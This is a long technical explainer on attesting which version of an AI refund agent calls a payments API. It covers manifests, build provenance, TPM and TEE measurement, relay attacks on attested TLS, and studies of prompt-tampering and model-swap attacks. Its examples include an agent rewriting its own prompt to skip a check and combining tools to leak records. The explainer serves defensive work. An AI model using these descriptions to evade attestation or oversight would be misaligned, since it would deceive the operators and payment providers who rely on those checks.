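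config:         sha256:e815...09da
system_prompt:  sha256:51ad...7c26
tools:          sha256:7d3e...f412
plugins:        sha256:08b9...a5e3
model:          models.example/large-2026-08-14
```

Hashing the whole list gives a single value for the agent:

*M* = SHA-256(serialise(manifest))

Serialising the manifest means turning it into bytes by fixed rules for details such as field order and spacing. Without these rules, two programs could compute different values for the same agent.

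| Edit | Image digest | Manifest value *M* |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence of a prompt fetched at start-up | Same | Changes |
| Spending limit in an environment variable | Same | Changes |
| Security fix to a library in the image | Changes | Changes |
| New release of a downloaded plugin | Same | Changes |
| New API key | Same | Same, because the manifest omits secrets |
| New code on a remote tool's server, same definition | Same | Same |
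| New model weights under the same model name | Same | Same |

The operator cannot hash the items in the last two rows because it has no copy of the remote code or weights. The Agent Identity Document from Grigor and colleagues has the same limit. It lists an agent's model and tools and how to verify each, and the agent's ID is the hash of the whole document. The sample document for a trading agent contains digests of the code that builds requests and reads replies, but identifies the model only by the name `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` and a web address.

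Other proposals hash fewer layers. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) derives an agent's identity from its prompt, tools and configuration. The *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026), an individual's IETF draft and not a standard, defines an "agent checksum" over the configuration, including the system prompt, tools and model parameters. The definition doesn't mention the agent program's own code, so a checksum over only the listed items would stay the same if a developer deleted the spending limit from `refund_agent.py`.

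Signed definitions can help with tools from outside suppliers. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs a versioned definition declaring the permissions the tool needs. The refund agent's manifest could include that definition, although the provider could still change the code behind it.

The payments company would benefit from asking for the full manifest along with *M*. With *M* alone, it can't tell an edited agent from a completely different one. With the manifest, it can require a particular image and configuration but allow a new prompt. Something other than the agent also needs to measure the running software and sign the resulting digests, because an altered agent could send the approved manifest.

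### An experiment that checked the model, tools and prompt

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested checks on three of these layers. They simulated eight organisations whose agents handled university work such as admissions and financial aid, and tested 14 attacks on two of those organisations. ATI compared an agent's model with the approved model before it ran. It also compared the module and function name of a web-search tool with those of the approved tool, and a hash of the system prompt with the approved hash. They ran each attack up to 75 times across five language models, and a panel of models judged whether the attack had failed.

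| Attack | Stopped before these checks | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Tampering with the tool | 81% | 100% |
| Tampering with the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| All 14 attacks | 61% | 76% |

The overall figure rose from 43% with no defences to 84% once ATI also checked permissions on each tool call. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the values behind these averages from how the checks work instead of running the trials. For the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the figure rose from 40% to 80%.

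The 100% results are close to inevitable, because the attack changes a value and the check compares that value with the original. The lower figures are more informative. The replacement model worked normally, so no refusal revealed the swap, and the models usually followed the altered prompt. The tool check looks weaker than its score suggests, since comparing names would presumably miss a function rewritten under its old name.

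Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the checks are "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". They did not measure executables, container images or hosts. The simulation also checked only the first agent that a request reached, whereas a payments API needs to check the agent that calls it. Their separate software package comes closer to checking the caller. The caller's organisation writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into an identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running. But the experiment did not test that package, and the agent's own host produces the report, so a compromised host can falsify it.

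### Linking a digest to a version

Nobody can work out "4.2.1" from `9b1c...e07f`. Somebody has to state that the two belong together. *Build provenance* is a statement from the system that built a release, saying what it built and from which source code. A simplified version for the refund agent might read:

```
output:   refund-agent image, sha256:9b1c...e07f
source:   git.shop.example/refund-agent, tag 4.2.1, commit 5e20...
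inputs:   Python base image, sha256:44d0...
builder:  build.shop.example/release
```

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification, grades how hard such a statement is to forge. Build Level 1 requires the statement to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key away from the build steps, so a developer who controls the build script can't use the key to sign a false statement.

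With Sigstore, an open-source signing project, a publisher doesn't have to guard a long-lived key. The build service proves its identity, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs the release and records the signature in a public log called Rekor. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, the documentation of a workload identity product, describes an attestor that can verify a Sigstore signature on a container's image and report when Rekor recorded it. The refund agent's operator could use such a check to give the live name to any image that its release builder had signed, without adding an entry for each release. But versions 4.2.1 and 4.2.2 would then get the same name.

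Provenance still depends on an honest build service. A *reproducible build* reduces that dependence, because anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce an identical file. If the payments company's reviewer has read the source of 4.2.1, rebuilds the image and gets `9b1c...e07f`, the digest belongs to the code the reviewer read. A Python image takes some care to reproduce, because compiled Python files normally record when their source file last changed, and an instruction to install "the latest" version of a library may fetch a different version next week.

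A script that the operator deploys unchanged needs no build, so the reviewer can hash the file directly. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses such a script to show how an outsider can rely on code it has never seen. An audit certifies properties of the script, and the vendor supplies that certificate instead of an expected digest. The payments company could require a certificate that the program enforces a spending limit.

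### Rollbacks and withdrawn versions

Suppose version 4.2.0 of an agent sometimes paid the same refund twice, and the company fixed the fault in 4.2.1. The signature, digest and provenance of 4.2.0 are still genuine, so an attacker who wants double refunds can try to put it back into service without forging anything.

The checking party needs a current list of acceptable versions, identified by digest. Such a list can permit 4.2.1 and exclude 4.2.0. A rule that the version number must never go down would also block 4.2.0, but it would stop the operator from returning to 4.2.1 if 4.2.2 turned out to be broken. The list needs a signature, a sequence number and an expiry date, or an attacker could supply an old list that still includes 4.2.0.

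A list of forbidden digests is weaker, because adding one space to a forbidden file changes its digest to one that is not on the list. The list can still catch unmodified copies of files known to be harmful. The sandboxing library nono computes digests of instruction files for this kind of check and for signed statements about those files.

Records of what has run can also miss a rollback. Wang reported that if an old, vulnerable program is already in IMA's log, running it again adds no new entry until the machine restarts. Checking every file locally before use helps. According to PDRIMA, an extension called IMA-Appraisal, which compares files with precomputed values, reduces the risk of rollback.

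Strict lists also cause false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail. The refund agent's operator would have to prepare for each operating system update, just as it does for each new release of the agent.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents revise their own instructions after a mistake, or install a tool when a task calls for one. If the refund agent adds the line "Regular customers are usually honest, so skip the photograph" to its prompt, the manifest value from that morning no longer describes the agent. Whether it is still version 4.2.1 depends on what the version number is used for.

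Under the strictest definition, every change creates a new version. The operator recalculates *M* after each edit, and the agent loses its approval until somebody accepts the new value. This defines a version exactly, but an agent that edits its prompt after every tenth customer could go through hundreds of versions in a day, and no reviewer would read them all.

Under a looser definition, version 4.2.1 means the state in which the agent started. That helps an investigator, especially if the operator keeps a log of later edits, but the payments company learns little from it about an agent that has been rewriting its instructions for six weeks.

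The operator can also limit the changes to an approved set. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, suggest that if an agent's tools are fixed when a session begins, the initial measurement could include them all. They say that no deployed solution yet handles tools loaded during a session. They also warn of a composition problem, in which tools that are harmless separately become dangerous together. If the refund agent had approved tools for reading customer records and sending email, it could combine them to leak the records.

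The version can instead cover only a fixed core, made up of the agent program, its configuration and the rules on what the agent may edit. Anything the agent writes for itself then counts as data, like a customer's message. But a line in the prompt can change behaviour as much as a line of code, so the core has to enforce any rule that matters. This approach seems the most practical for the refund agent. If code that the agent can't edit enforces the $4,000 limit, the payments company can approve that code and let the prompt vary. If the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, the company should not accept an agent that can rewrite that sentence.

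## Measuring code and proving the result to another machine

The digests in the manifest must come from something other than the refund agent and be signed with a key the agent doesn't control.

### Why a program cannot vouch for itself

An altered copy of the refund agent can send the approved digest without hashing anything. It can also pass a check in which the API sends a random number and asks for a hash of that number and the agent's files together, because it can keep a clean set of the 4.2.1 files on disk and hash those.

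So another component has to hash the agent. The kernel could do this because it starts the agent, but an attacker may have altered the kernel to report the expected digest. The bootloader, the small program that loads the kernel, could hash the kernel first, and the machine's firmware could hash the bootloader. Each check can be trusted only if the layer performing it is unaltered, so the chain has to start with code that no software on the machine can change, such as instructions in read-only memory.

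Nothing on the machine measures that bottom layer, so a remote party has to accept it on the manufacturer's word. The IETF's general description of attestation, RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), calls such a component a root of trust.

The layers above the root are trustworthy only if each one hashes the next before starting it. Before it starts, the next component is data and can't interfere. Once it runs, it can change whatever it can reach, including a digest in ordinary memory. The machine therefore has to store the digests where later software can add to them but not remove them.

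### Measured boot with a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) provides such a place. It is a small security chip, or an equivalent function inside another chip, and most follow the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, a specification that became an international standard in 2015. The TPM contains platform configuration registers (PCRs), each the size of one digest. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software cannot set a register directly. It can only send the TPM a digest, which the TPM combines with the register's current value:

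new register = SHA-256(old register || digest of the next component)

The symbol || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. This operation is called *extend*. If a register starts at zero and the machine loads a bootloader, a kernel and the refund agent, the register goes through these values:

```
R0 = 0
R1 = SHA-256(R0 || digest of bootloader)
R2 = SHA-256(R1 || digest of kernel)
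R3 = SHA-256(R2 || digest of refund agent)
```

SHA-256 is too complex to compute mentally, but a toy rule shows the effect. The rule multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the new digest, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the digests are 12 for the bootloader, 30 for the kernel and 45 for the agent.

| What the machine loads, in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
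|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader, kernel, agent | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Bootloader, agent, kernel | 12 | 28 | 24 |
| Bootloader, altered kernel (digest 31), agent | 12 | 14 | 42 |

Swapping two components or altering one changes the final value. Under the toy rule, however, an attacker who controls the altered kernel can see 14 in the register and claim that the agent's digest is 38. Since 7 × 14 + 38 = 136, the remainder is 35, the same value that an honest start produces. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find an input that gives one particular 256-bit output, which would take on the order of 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. In *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of their book on the TPM, Arthur and Challener give this one-way property as the reason nobody can remove a measurement.

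The TPM depends on another component to feed it values, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, and does not inspect the machine itself. If an attacker replaces the first piece of firmware with one that sends false digests, the registers will still look correct, so the chain has to begin in code that an attacker can't replace.

Real chains are much longer than three components. *PCR Boot Events*, from the open-source networking project strongSwan, lists 136 events that one Ubuntu computer recorded in its registers while starting. A register's final value does not show what went into it, so the machine also keeps an event log of the individual digests. The log needs no protection of its own because anyone who has it can repeat the extend operations, and a false line would produce a result that doesn't match the register.

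This works only if the same software always produces the same values. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation for widely used open-source firmware, therefore excludes from measurement anything that varies between starts, such as the clock, fan speed or number of earlier boots. The firmware records the keys and lists that control Secure Boot, a separate feature that blocks software without an approved signature. Measured boot instead lets an altered kernel run and leaves a record that somebody else can check.

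A rented machine may record less. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* says that PCR0 and PCR1, which normally cover the firmware that runs first, hold constant values on its EC2 machines. AWS controls that firmware and wants to update it without breaking customers' checks. A payments company that compared PCR0 on such a machine with an expected value would learn nothing about the firmware.

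The chain also doesn't extend to the refund agent automatically. After the kernel starts, something has to hash the agent and extend the digest into a register. IMA can do this on Linux, but for Python programs it may record only the interpreter.

### The quote and its nonce

If ordinary software on the machine read the registers and sent them to the payments company, it could send any numbers it liked. The TPM therefore signs them itself. The signed report is a *quote*, and in simplified form it looks like this:

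*q* = (digest of the selected registers, nonce)

*s* = Sign(attestation key, *q*)

The private attestation key stays in the TPM, which uses it only to sign statements of this kind. Each TPM also has an endorsement key, which its maker usually certifies. According to OpenSecurityTraining's course material on the TPM, the endorsement key is used only to certify attestation keys. This creates a chain of trust from the maker, through the endorsement key, to the attestation key that signed the quote.

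The *nonce* is a random number that the checking party has never used before. Without it, an attacker could start the company's server with genuine software on Monday, save a quote, restart it on Tuesday with an altered kernel and send Monday's quote. The signature would still be valid. With a nonce, the check has these steps:

1. The checking party sends a nonce to the machine.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with the current registers.
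3. The machine returns the quote, the event log and the certificates.
4. The checking party follows the certificates to the TPM's maker, then verifies the signature and the nonce.
5. It repeats the extend operations from the log and confirms that the result matches the signed registers.
6. It compares each digest in the log with the values it expects.

Monday's quote fails at the fourth step because it contains the wrong nonce. A new quote passes that step but contains Tuesday's registers, so the altered kernel shows up in the last step.

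Birkholz and colleagues warn that a nonce limits how old the signature can be, but not the measurement. Suppose the server hashed the refund agent when it started on Monday at 09:00. On Friday at 14:00, the payments company sends a nonce and finishes checking the reply three seconds later. The signature is at most three seconds old, but the measurement is 101 hours old. The company can bound the measurement's age by adding those three seconds to the interval between measuring and signing, but it has to trust the server to report that interval correctly.

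Timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but they need a trustworthy clock. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area. A separate service can instead send many machines the same new identifier at regular intervals. The checking party then doesn't have to remember a different number for each machine, but an attacker who delays the identifiers can make old evidence look current.

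### Launch measurement in trusted execution environments

A TPM records what the machine loaded, but it leaves the operating system and hypervisor in full control of the refund agent's memory. An administrator could change the spending limit in memory without changing any of the TPM's registers. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) uses hardware to isolate an area of memory, which is meant to stop even the host's operating system from reading or altering it.

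Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and the protected machine is called a confidential virtual machine. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes Nitro Enclaves as "locked-down virtual machines with support for attestation". An enclave runs beside an ordinary EC2 machine, called its parent instance.

All three record a measurement of what the TEE starts with, and can later produce a signed report containing it.

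| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Initial memory contents | Initial memory contents and processor state | The enclave image, including kernel and application |
| Source of the measurement | The TDX module, Intel software that runs in a protected processor mode | The AMD Secure Processor, a separate core in the chip | The Nitro Hypervisor |
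| Key that signs | The attestation key of an Intel program called the Quoting Enclave | Usually the VCEK, a key specific to one chip and firmware version | A key that AWS certifies for the Nitro system |
| Where the certificates lead | Through a certificate for that processor to Intel's root | Through an AMD intermediate certificate to AMD's root | Through intermediate certificates to AWS's root |

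The launch measurement of a confidential virtual machine often doesn't cover the refund agent, because the initial memory may contain only firmware, which loads a kernel, which loads everything else. A machine running the refund agent could therefore have the same launch measurement as one running the company's website. To cover the agent, the software inside the machine has to continue the chain with its own extend operations. TDX has four additional registers for this, and an SEV-SNP machine can run a virtual TPM, a program that does the job of a TPM chip.

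A Nitro enclave's measurements come closer to identifying the agent because the enclave image includes the application. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, each a SHA-384 digest. PCR0 covers the image, PCR1 the kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 the application. PCR3 identifies the parent instance's role (a set of AWS permissions), PCR4 the parent instance itself, and PCR8 the image signer's certificate.

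According to AWS's documentation, PCR3 is the hash of 48 zero bytes followed by the role's full name. This is the same calculation as extending an empty register once, with the name in place of a digest, although the documentation describes the zeros as padding. The payments company could therefore compute the expected value from the name alone.

AWS recommends checking PCR3 and PCR8 together for flexibility, because the check still works when the image changes. But with this check alone, the payments company can't tell which version is running. Version 4.2.0, the one with the double refunds, had the same role and signer as 4.2.1, so only PCR0 or PCR2 would distinguish them. An enclave in debug mode reports zeros in every register, so the payments company also has to reject all-zero values.

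To check a Nitro document, the payments company follows its certificates to a root that AWS publishes and that is valid for 30 years, according to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*. The document also has optional fields for a nonce, a public key and other data, each up to 1,024 bytes. The refund agent could hash its downloaded prompt and put the digest in the last of these fields. Normally an agent's statement about its own prompt would be worthless, but here PCR0 shows which code computed the digest. (The public key helps to connect the document to a particular API request, which needs further steps.)

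The choice of TEE also determines whom the payments company has to trust. With TDX or SEV-SNP in a rented data centre, the chip maker and the cloud provider are usually different firms. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS runs the machines, writes the hypervisor and owns the root certificate. This may be fine for a payments company that mainly worries about the refund agent's operator, but it is less useful to someone who wants protection from AWS.

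### What can change after loading

A launch measurement describes the moment when the software loaded. Suppose the refund agent starts cleanly at 09:00 inside a confidential virtual machine, and one of these things happens at 11:00:

| Event at 11:00 | Does the launch measurement change? | Does the TEE prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator of the host tries to overwrite the agent's memory | No | Yes, unless the attacker has a way to break the TEE |
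| An attacker sends data that exploits a bug in the agent's HTTP library | No | No |
| The agent downloads a new system prompt | No | No |
| The operator restarts the virtual machine with different firmware | Yes | No, but the next report shows it |

The TEE protects the agent from the host, but not from faults in the agent's own code. If an intruder exploits such a fault, the intruder's instructions run inside the protected memory with the agent's privileges. A report made at 11:05 still contains the approved digests, because it accurately describes what loaded at 09:00.

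Measuring more often helps in some of these cases. If the kernel records each new program as it loads, and the checking party asks for a new quote every minute, a program that the intruder installs may appear in the log, but code that the intruder injects into a running process will not. The operator can also restart the agent from the approved image every hour, which removes the intruder but doesn't fix the bug. Checking that a running program still follows its own code is harder, and none of the three launch measurements does it.

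### The roles in RFC 9334

So far a single "checking party" has done everything, but the payments company may not want to keep lists of kernel digests or learn three certificate formats. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among roles. The *attester* is the machine that produces signed measurements, called *evidence*. The *verifier* checks the evidence and signs an *attestation result*. The *relying party*, here the payments API, uses the result to make a decision.

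The verifier needs information from two other roles. An *endorser*, typically the hardware maker, states that a device can be relied on to measure and sign correctly. A *reference value provider* supplies the values that approved software should produce. One organisation can have several roles, and the payments company could run its own verifier.

Suppose the refund agent runs in an SEV-SNP virtual machine with a virtual TPM. Its evidence then takes this route:

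1. The verifier sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
2. The AMD Secure Processor signs a report with the launch measurement and the nonce. The virtual TPM signs a quote with the registers for the kernel and the agent. Software on the machine sends both to the verifier, along with the event log.
3. The verifier follows the report's certificates to AMD, the endorser. It also checks that the virtual TPM's key belongs to this machine, for instance because the AMD report contains the key's digest.
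4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs a result, for example "genuine SEV-SNP machine, refund agent 4.2.1, valid until 14:10", and returns it.
6. The agent attaches the result to its refund request. The payments API checks the verifier's signature and the expiry time, then applies its own rules.

The comparison in the fourth step might look like this, with invented values:

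| Item | Value in the evidence | Reference value or rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | `c3a8...5d11` | Equal to the number just sent | Pass |
| AMD firmware version | 23 | At least 21 | Pass |
| Launch measurement | `61fe...b209` | Equal to `61fe...b209` | Pass |
| Kernel digest | `b70d...3ce4` | One of two approved kernels | Pass |
| Agent image digest | `9b1c...e07f` | Equal to the digest for 4.2.1 | Pass |

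Birkholz and colleagues also allow rules that accept a range or set of values instead of one exact value, which helps during an update. Approving two kernels for a week lets the operator replace machines gradually without causing false alarms.

If the machine were running version 4.2.0, only the last row would fail. The verifier could return a plain failure or report that the platform is genuine but the agent version is not approved. With the more detailed result, the payments API could still pay refunds up to $40 and refuse the $4,000 ones.

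A match is only as reliable as the process that produced the reference value. If the operator supplies the digest for "4.2.1" and nobody checks it, that digest could belong to a version without a spending limit, and the evidence would still match. The payments company wants to rely on code it has reviewed, so it should supply the agent's digest itself or get it from its reviewer. The kernel digest could reasonably come from the company that publishes the operating system.

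In the route above, which Birkholz and colleagues call the *passport model*, the agent collects a result from the verifier and shows it to the API. In their *background-check model*, the agent sends its evidence to the API, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model suits an agent that makes many small calls, because the agent can reuse a result until it expires, even if the verifier is briefly unavailable. The background-check model lets the payments API require new evidence for a large refund, but the verifier has to be available at that moment.

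The background-check model may also reveal more than the passport model, because the evidence passes through the payments company. That evidence can show that a machine runs a weak version of its firmware, which would help an attacker. A passport can leave out such details.

RFC 9334 doesn't require special hardware. Its architecture also allows isolation by an ordinary operating system, which Birkholz and colleagues describe as a minimal level of protection. A payments company that receives an "attestation result" should ask what produced the evidence, because the term covers both strong and weak methods, as does "posture assessment" in the IETF's draft for AI agents.

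### Omega: measuring the agent, the model and the policy

These methods can cover more of an AI agent if its model runs on the same system, which can then hash the model's weights. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents and their model in one confidential virtual machine and attests them in layers.

Omega uses a feature of SEV-SNP that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels. A small monitor with a virtual TPM runs at the highest level. The software that starts agents and enforces rules on them runs at the next level, and the agents and the model run at the lowest of the three. In this design, a faulty or malicious agent cannot alter the measurements or the rules, because the hardware blocks its access to the memory that holds them.

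The AMD chip measures the monitor, the monitor measures the firmware, and the firmware measures the kernel. Unlike ordinary measured boot, Omega compares each measurement with a reference value inside the monitor and stops if the two differ. It also attests the graphics processor that runs the model, an NVIDIA H100 with its own protected mode, and includes a hash of that processor's report in the AMD report.

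On an application's first use, Omega hashes the agent's code, the model, any additional weights and the policy, and keeps the digests in protected memory. For each later request, it hashes only the new data (the input, the user's policy and the output) and combines these digests with the stored ones. Bodea and colleagues call this *differential attestation*.

They measured the cost on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100, averaging over 100 runs:

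| What Omega attests | Time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

Repeating every step for each request would take 25.7 seconds. If the refund agent handled 1,000 requests one after another, attestation alone would take about 7 hours. Doing the first three steps once and only the last for each request would cut this to less than 4 minutes. This is reliable only if the stored digests still describe what is in memory, so it has the same weakness as any load-time measurement. Bodea and colleagues say they do not try to defend against a component being compromised after they have validated it.

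Attesting the policy is useful because the policy limits which tools an agent can call and how often. A policy for the refund agent could allow one call to the refund tool per customer request. Bodea and colleagues tested such rules with malicious prompts in five categories. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without the rules and in none with them, although in one category this depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. The rules only partly restored the agent's ability to do its work. With one model, the share of tasks that led to the correct tool call fell from 99% to 71.2% under attack and recovered to 81% with the rules on.

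Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype without the design's privilege levels and measured boot chain, so they did not show that the monitor can protect its measurements from a hostile agent. From a separate test, they estimated that the privilege levels add at most 0.03% overhead. Their comparison of agents' task completion times also leaves out the time spent computing measurements.

Omega's attestation protocol was checked with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The check proved that a valid report implies a genuine Omega instance, assuming that the hardware reports work correctly. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the prototype's code.

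Omega sends its report to the user who gave the agent a task, but the payments API is a tool that the agent calls. The payments company would need Omega to send the API a report too, and would have to connect that report to the refund request.

### Attesting the record of an action

A payments company may also want to investigate a refund weeks later. The refund agent could sign a record of what it did, who authorised it and what happened, but an altered agent could sign a false record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes attaching such records to evidence about the machine, using the roles defined in RFC 9334.

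This works because a TPM quote can include extra data. Sokolov hashes the outcome in the agent's record, combines the hash with a new nonce and has the TPM sign the combination along with its registers. One register contains a digest for the model, so swapping the model would change the quote. A reviewer then uses the record to judge whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the quote to judge whether the platform is *attested*, *contested* (the measurements differ from the reference values) or *expired* (the evidence is too old).

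A refund could then be "authorised, contested", meaning the record looks correct but the machine was not running the approved software, which a signed record alone would not show.

Sokolov ran four tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected registers, new nonce | Attested |
| A different model digest in the register | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

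All four tests came out as designed, which was predictable, as were the perfect scores in Nguyen and Husain's experiment. Sokolov describes these tests as a demonstration that the method is feasible. They ran on one developer's workstation with a software TPM, a program that imitates the chip. Someone who controlled that workstation could read the program's keys and sign any register values they wanted, so the tests give no evidence that the method protects against a dishonest operator.

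The other parts were stand-ins too. Sokolov put a labelled digest in the register without hashing a real model, and used an invented action record that was authorised in every test. The checker did not trace certificates back to a hardware maker. Sokolov reports no timings, so we don't know how much time a quote for every refund would add. The IETF published a standard token format for attestation in 2025, but Sokolov notes that its vocabulary for results was still in draft.

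A real TPM would fix the problem with the keys, but it would still sign whatever extra data the software sent. An intruder who took over the refund agent after a clean start could write a record of a 40-dollar refund that never happened, hash its outcome with the new nonce and obtain a valid quote, so the reviewer would see "authorised, attested".

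## Tying the proof to a particular API request

Suppose the payments API receives a refund request together with a valid attestation result for version 4.2.1 of the refund agent. The altered copy without a spending limit could still have sent the request, because the result describes a program on some machine, which may not be the program that sent the request.

### The missing premise

The payments company would like to reason as follows:

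1. A genuine AMD processor signed the evidence.
2. The evidence is recent, because it contains the nonce that the verifier just sent.
3. The measurements match the reference values for version 4.2.1.
4. The signature on the refund request is valid under the public key *pk*.
5. Therefore, version 4.2.1 sent the refund request.

The argument also needs the premise that only the measured program can sign with the private key matching *pk*. Without this premise, the conclusion can be false even if everything above it is true. An attacker could run an untouched copy of 4.2.1 on a rented machine, collect its evidence, and attach it to a request that another program wrote and signed with its own key.

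### Putting the key into the evidence

Hardware reports have a field that the software on the machine can fill in, and the refund agent can use it to supply the missing premise:

1. When it starts, the agent generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk* inside its protected memory.
2. It asks the chip for a report and supplies *d* = SHA-256(*pk* || nonce) for the free field.
3. The chip signs *d* together with the measurements.
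4. The verifier computes *d* again from the key and the nonce, compares it with the signed value, and checks that the agent can sign with *sk*.

An attacker who substitutes another public key fails the last step, because the new key gives a different digest.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) points out that AMD's firmware copies the value into the report without interpreting it. A valid report therefore doesn't show how the program made the key or whether anyone else has a copy. The payments company has to learn that from the code, so its reviewer should confirm that 4.2.1 generates the key itself, never exports it, and runs where no other program can fill in the field. If the measurements cover only the firmware and kernel, an altered agent on the same machine can get a valid report for its own key.

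Correct code can also generate an insecure key. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, in which an instruction for generating random numbers could return predictable values while signalling success. Copying a virtual machine causes a similar problem if both copies continue from the same random-number generator state and generate the same key.

How much of the agent runs inside the protected area also matters. *PRA-TLS* covers systems such as Intel SGX, which protect only a part of the program called an enclave. An attacker can call a genuine enclave from a tampered application, and the enclave's evidence remains valid. If only the refund agent's signing routine ran in an enclave, the copy without a spending limit could pass it a 4,000-dollar refund and get back a valid signature. The paper proposes a trusted daemon that measures the calling application each time it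 uses the enclave. This works only if nobody alters the kernel after start-up, and SGX normally works without that assumption. Running the whole agent program in a confidential virtual machine is simpler, because the code that enforces the limit is in the same protected area as the key.

### Relay and attested TLS

In a *relay*, an attacker presents a genuine machine's evidence as if it described their own program. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can pass the nonce to the genuine machine and return its answer. The API can prevent relays by also requiring a signature made with an attested key. The attacker then has to steal the key or get the genuine agent to sign the attacker's request.

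Many designs, known as *attested TLS*, tie the evidence to a request while two programs set up an encrypted channel. In the TLS handshake, each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half, called a key share. The two sides derive the channel's encryption keys from these shares. A side proves its identity by signing the handshake with a separate, reusable key. One design, RA-TLS, puts the evidence in the certificate for the reusable key.

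Most of this research concerns a server that proves to a client what software it is running, such as a confidential AI service that receives private prompts. The refund agent is a client that has to prove this to a server, so the findings apply to it only by analogy.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found that an attacker could divert a client to a different server under Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed IETF standard. Both protocols replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the client can verify what software the server runs but not whose server it is. A payments API with the same flaw could confirm that a copy of version 4.2.1 was calling, but not which company ran it.

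Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues then assumed a fix for diversion and looked for relays. They used ProVerif, a protocol checker like Tamarin, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake, including nonces, the server's public key and combinations of the two. All seven allowed relays. The flaw was reported to a vendor in October 2025, and Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026 for CVE-2026-33697, which has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The proposed standard was withdrawn in July, and another vendor, Privasys, abandoned the approach in September. According to Sardar (2026), Meta's design was also vulnerable, even though Trail of Bits had reviewed it, but without formal methods.

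*Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, confirms from Cocos AI's side that its evidence was tied to the server's public key but not to the particular TLS session. The paper reports a new design that ties the evidence to the keys that encrypt the handshake. Sardar and colleagues want a stronger link, to the keys that encrypt the application's data, and doubt that evidence exchanged during the handshake can provide it.

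The attacks assume that the attacker has the TLS private key, and people disagree about how likely that is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats evidence tied to the server's certificate as robust and only evidence tied to a bare nonce as weak, because under its assumptions a key can leak only through a physical attack on the machine. Those assumptions seem optimistic, since a TEE does not protect a program from faults in its own libraries. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a widely used TLS library, let outsiders read private keys from a server's memory over the network.

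Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, compare designs by which key a thief would need and how long the evidence for that key stays usable:

| Design | Key that the evidence endorses | How long the link lasts |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS | The server's reusable TLS key | Until the operator renews it |
| RA-TLS with a certificate from an authority | The same reusable key, which also proves the server's name | Long-lived |
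| TLSLatch | The temporary key for the current connection | That connection |

Gu and colleagues' own system, TLSLatch, puts a digest of the server's key share into the evidence. The client computes a digest of the share it received, and its machine holds back outgoing data until the two digests match. For mutual attestation, TLSLatch does the same with the client's share, and the refund agent needs attestation in this direction. Gu and colleagues prove that an attacker who steals only the reusable key can't use a copy of it to carry out a relay. The proof assumes that the software on the attested machine endorses only key shares made there, and it doesn't cover resumed sessions.

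They also offer a lower-overhead mode that checks many connections in one batch afterwards. This would be a poor fit for a payments API, which would issue refunds before verifying who had requested them.

Another option is to exchange evidence after the handshake, over the established channel. Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on this approach in March 2026, but Sardar also promotes it as the alternative, and a lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than a security proof.

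### Sending the evidence or exchanging it first

The agent can send its evidence to the payments API (the background-check model) or first exchange it for a short-lived credential tied to the same key (the passport model). Both can be secure.

| | Evidence goes to the API | Agent exchanges evidence for a credential |
|---|---|---|
| What the API learns about the machine | Firmware, kernel and other measured details | Only what the issuer puts in the credential |
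| What an outside verifier learns | That this API has a request from this agent | Possibly nothing about where the agent uses the credential |
| Delay | A check for each new piece of evidence | One check per credential |
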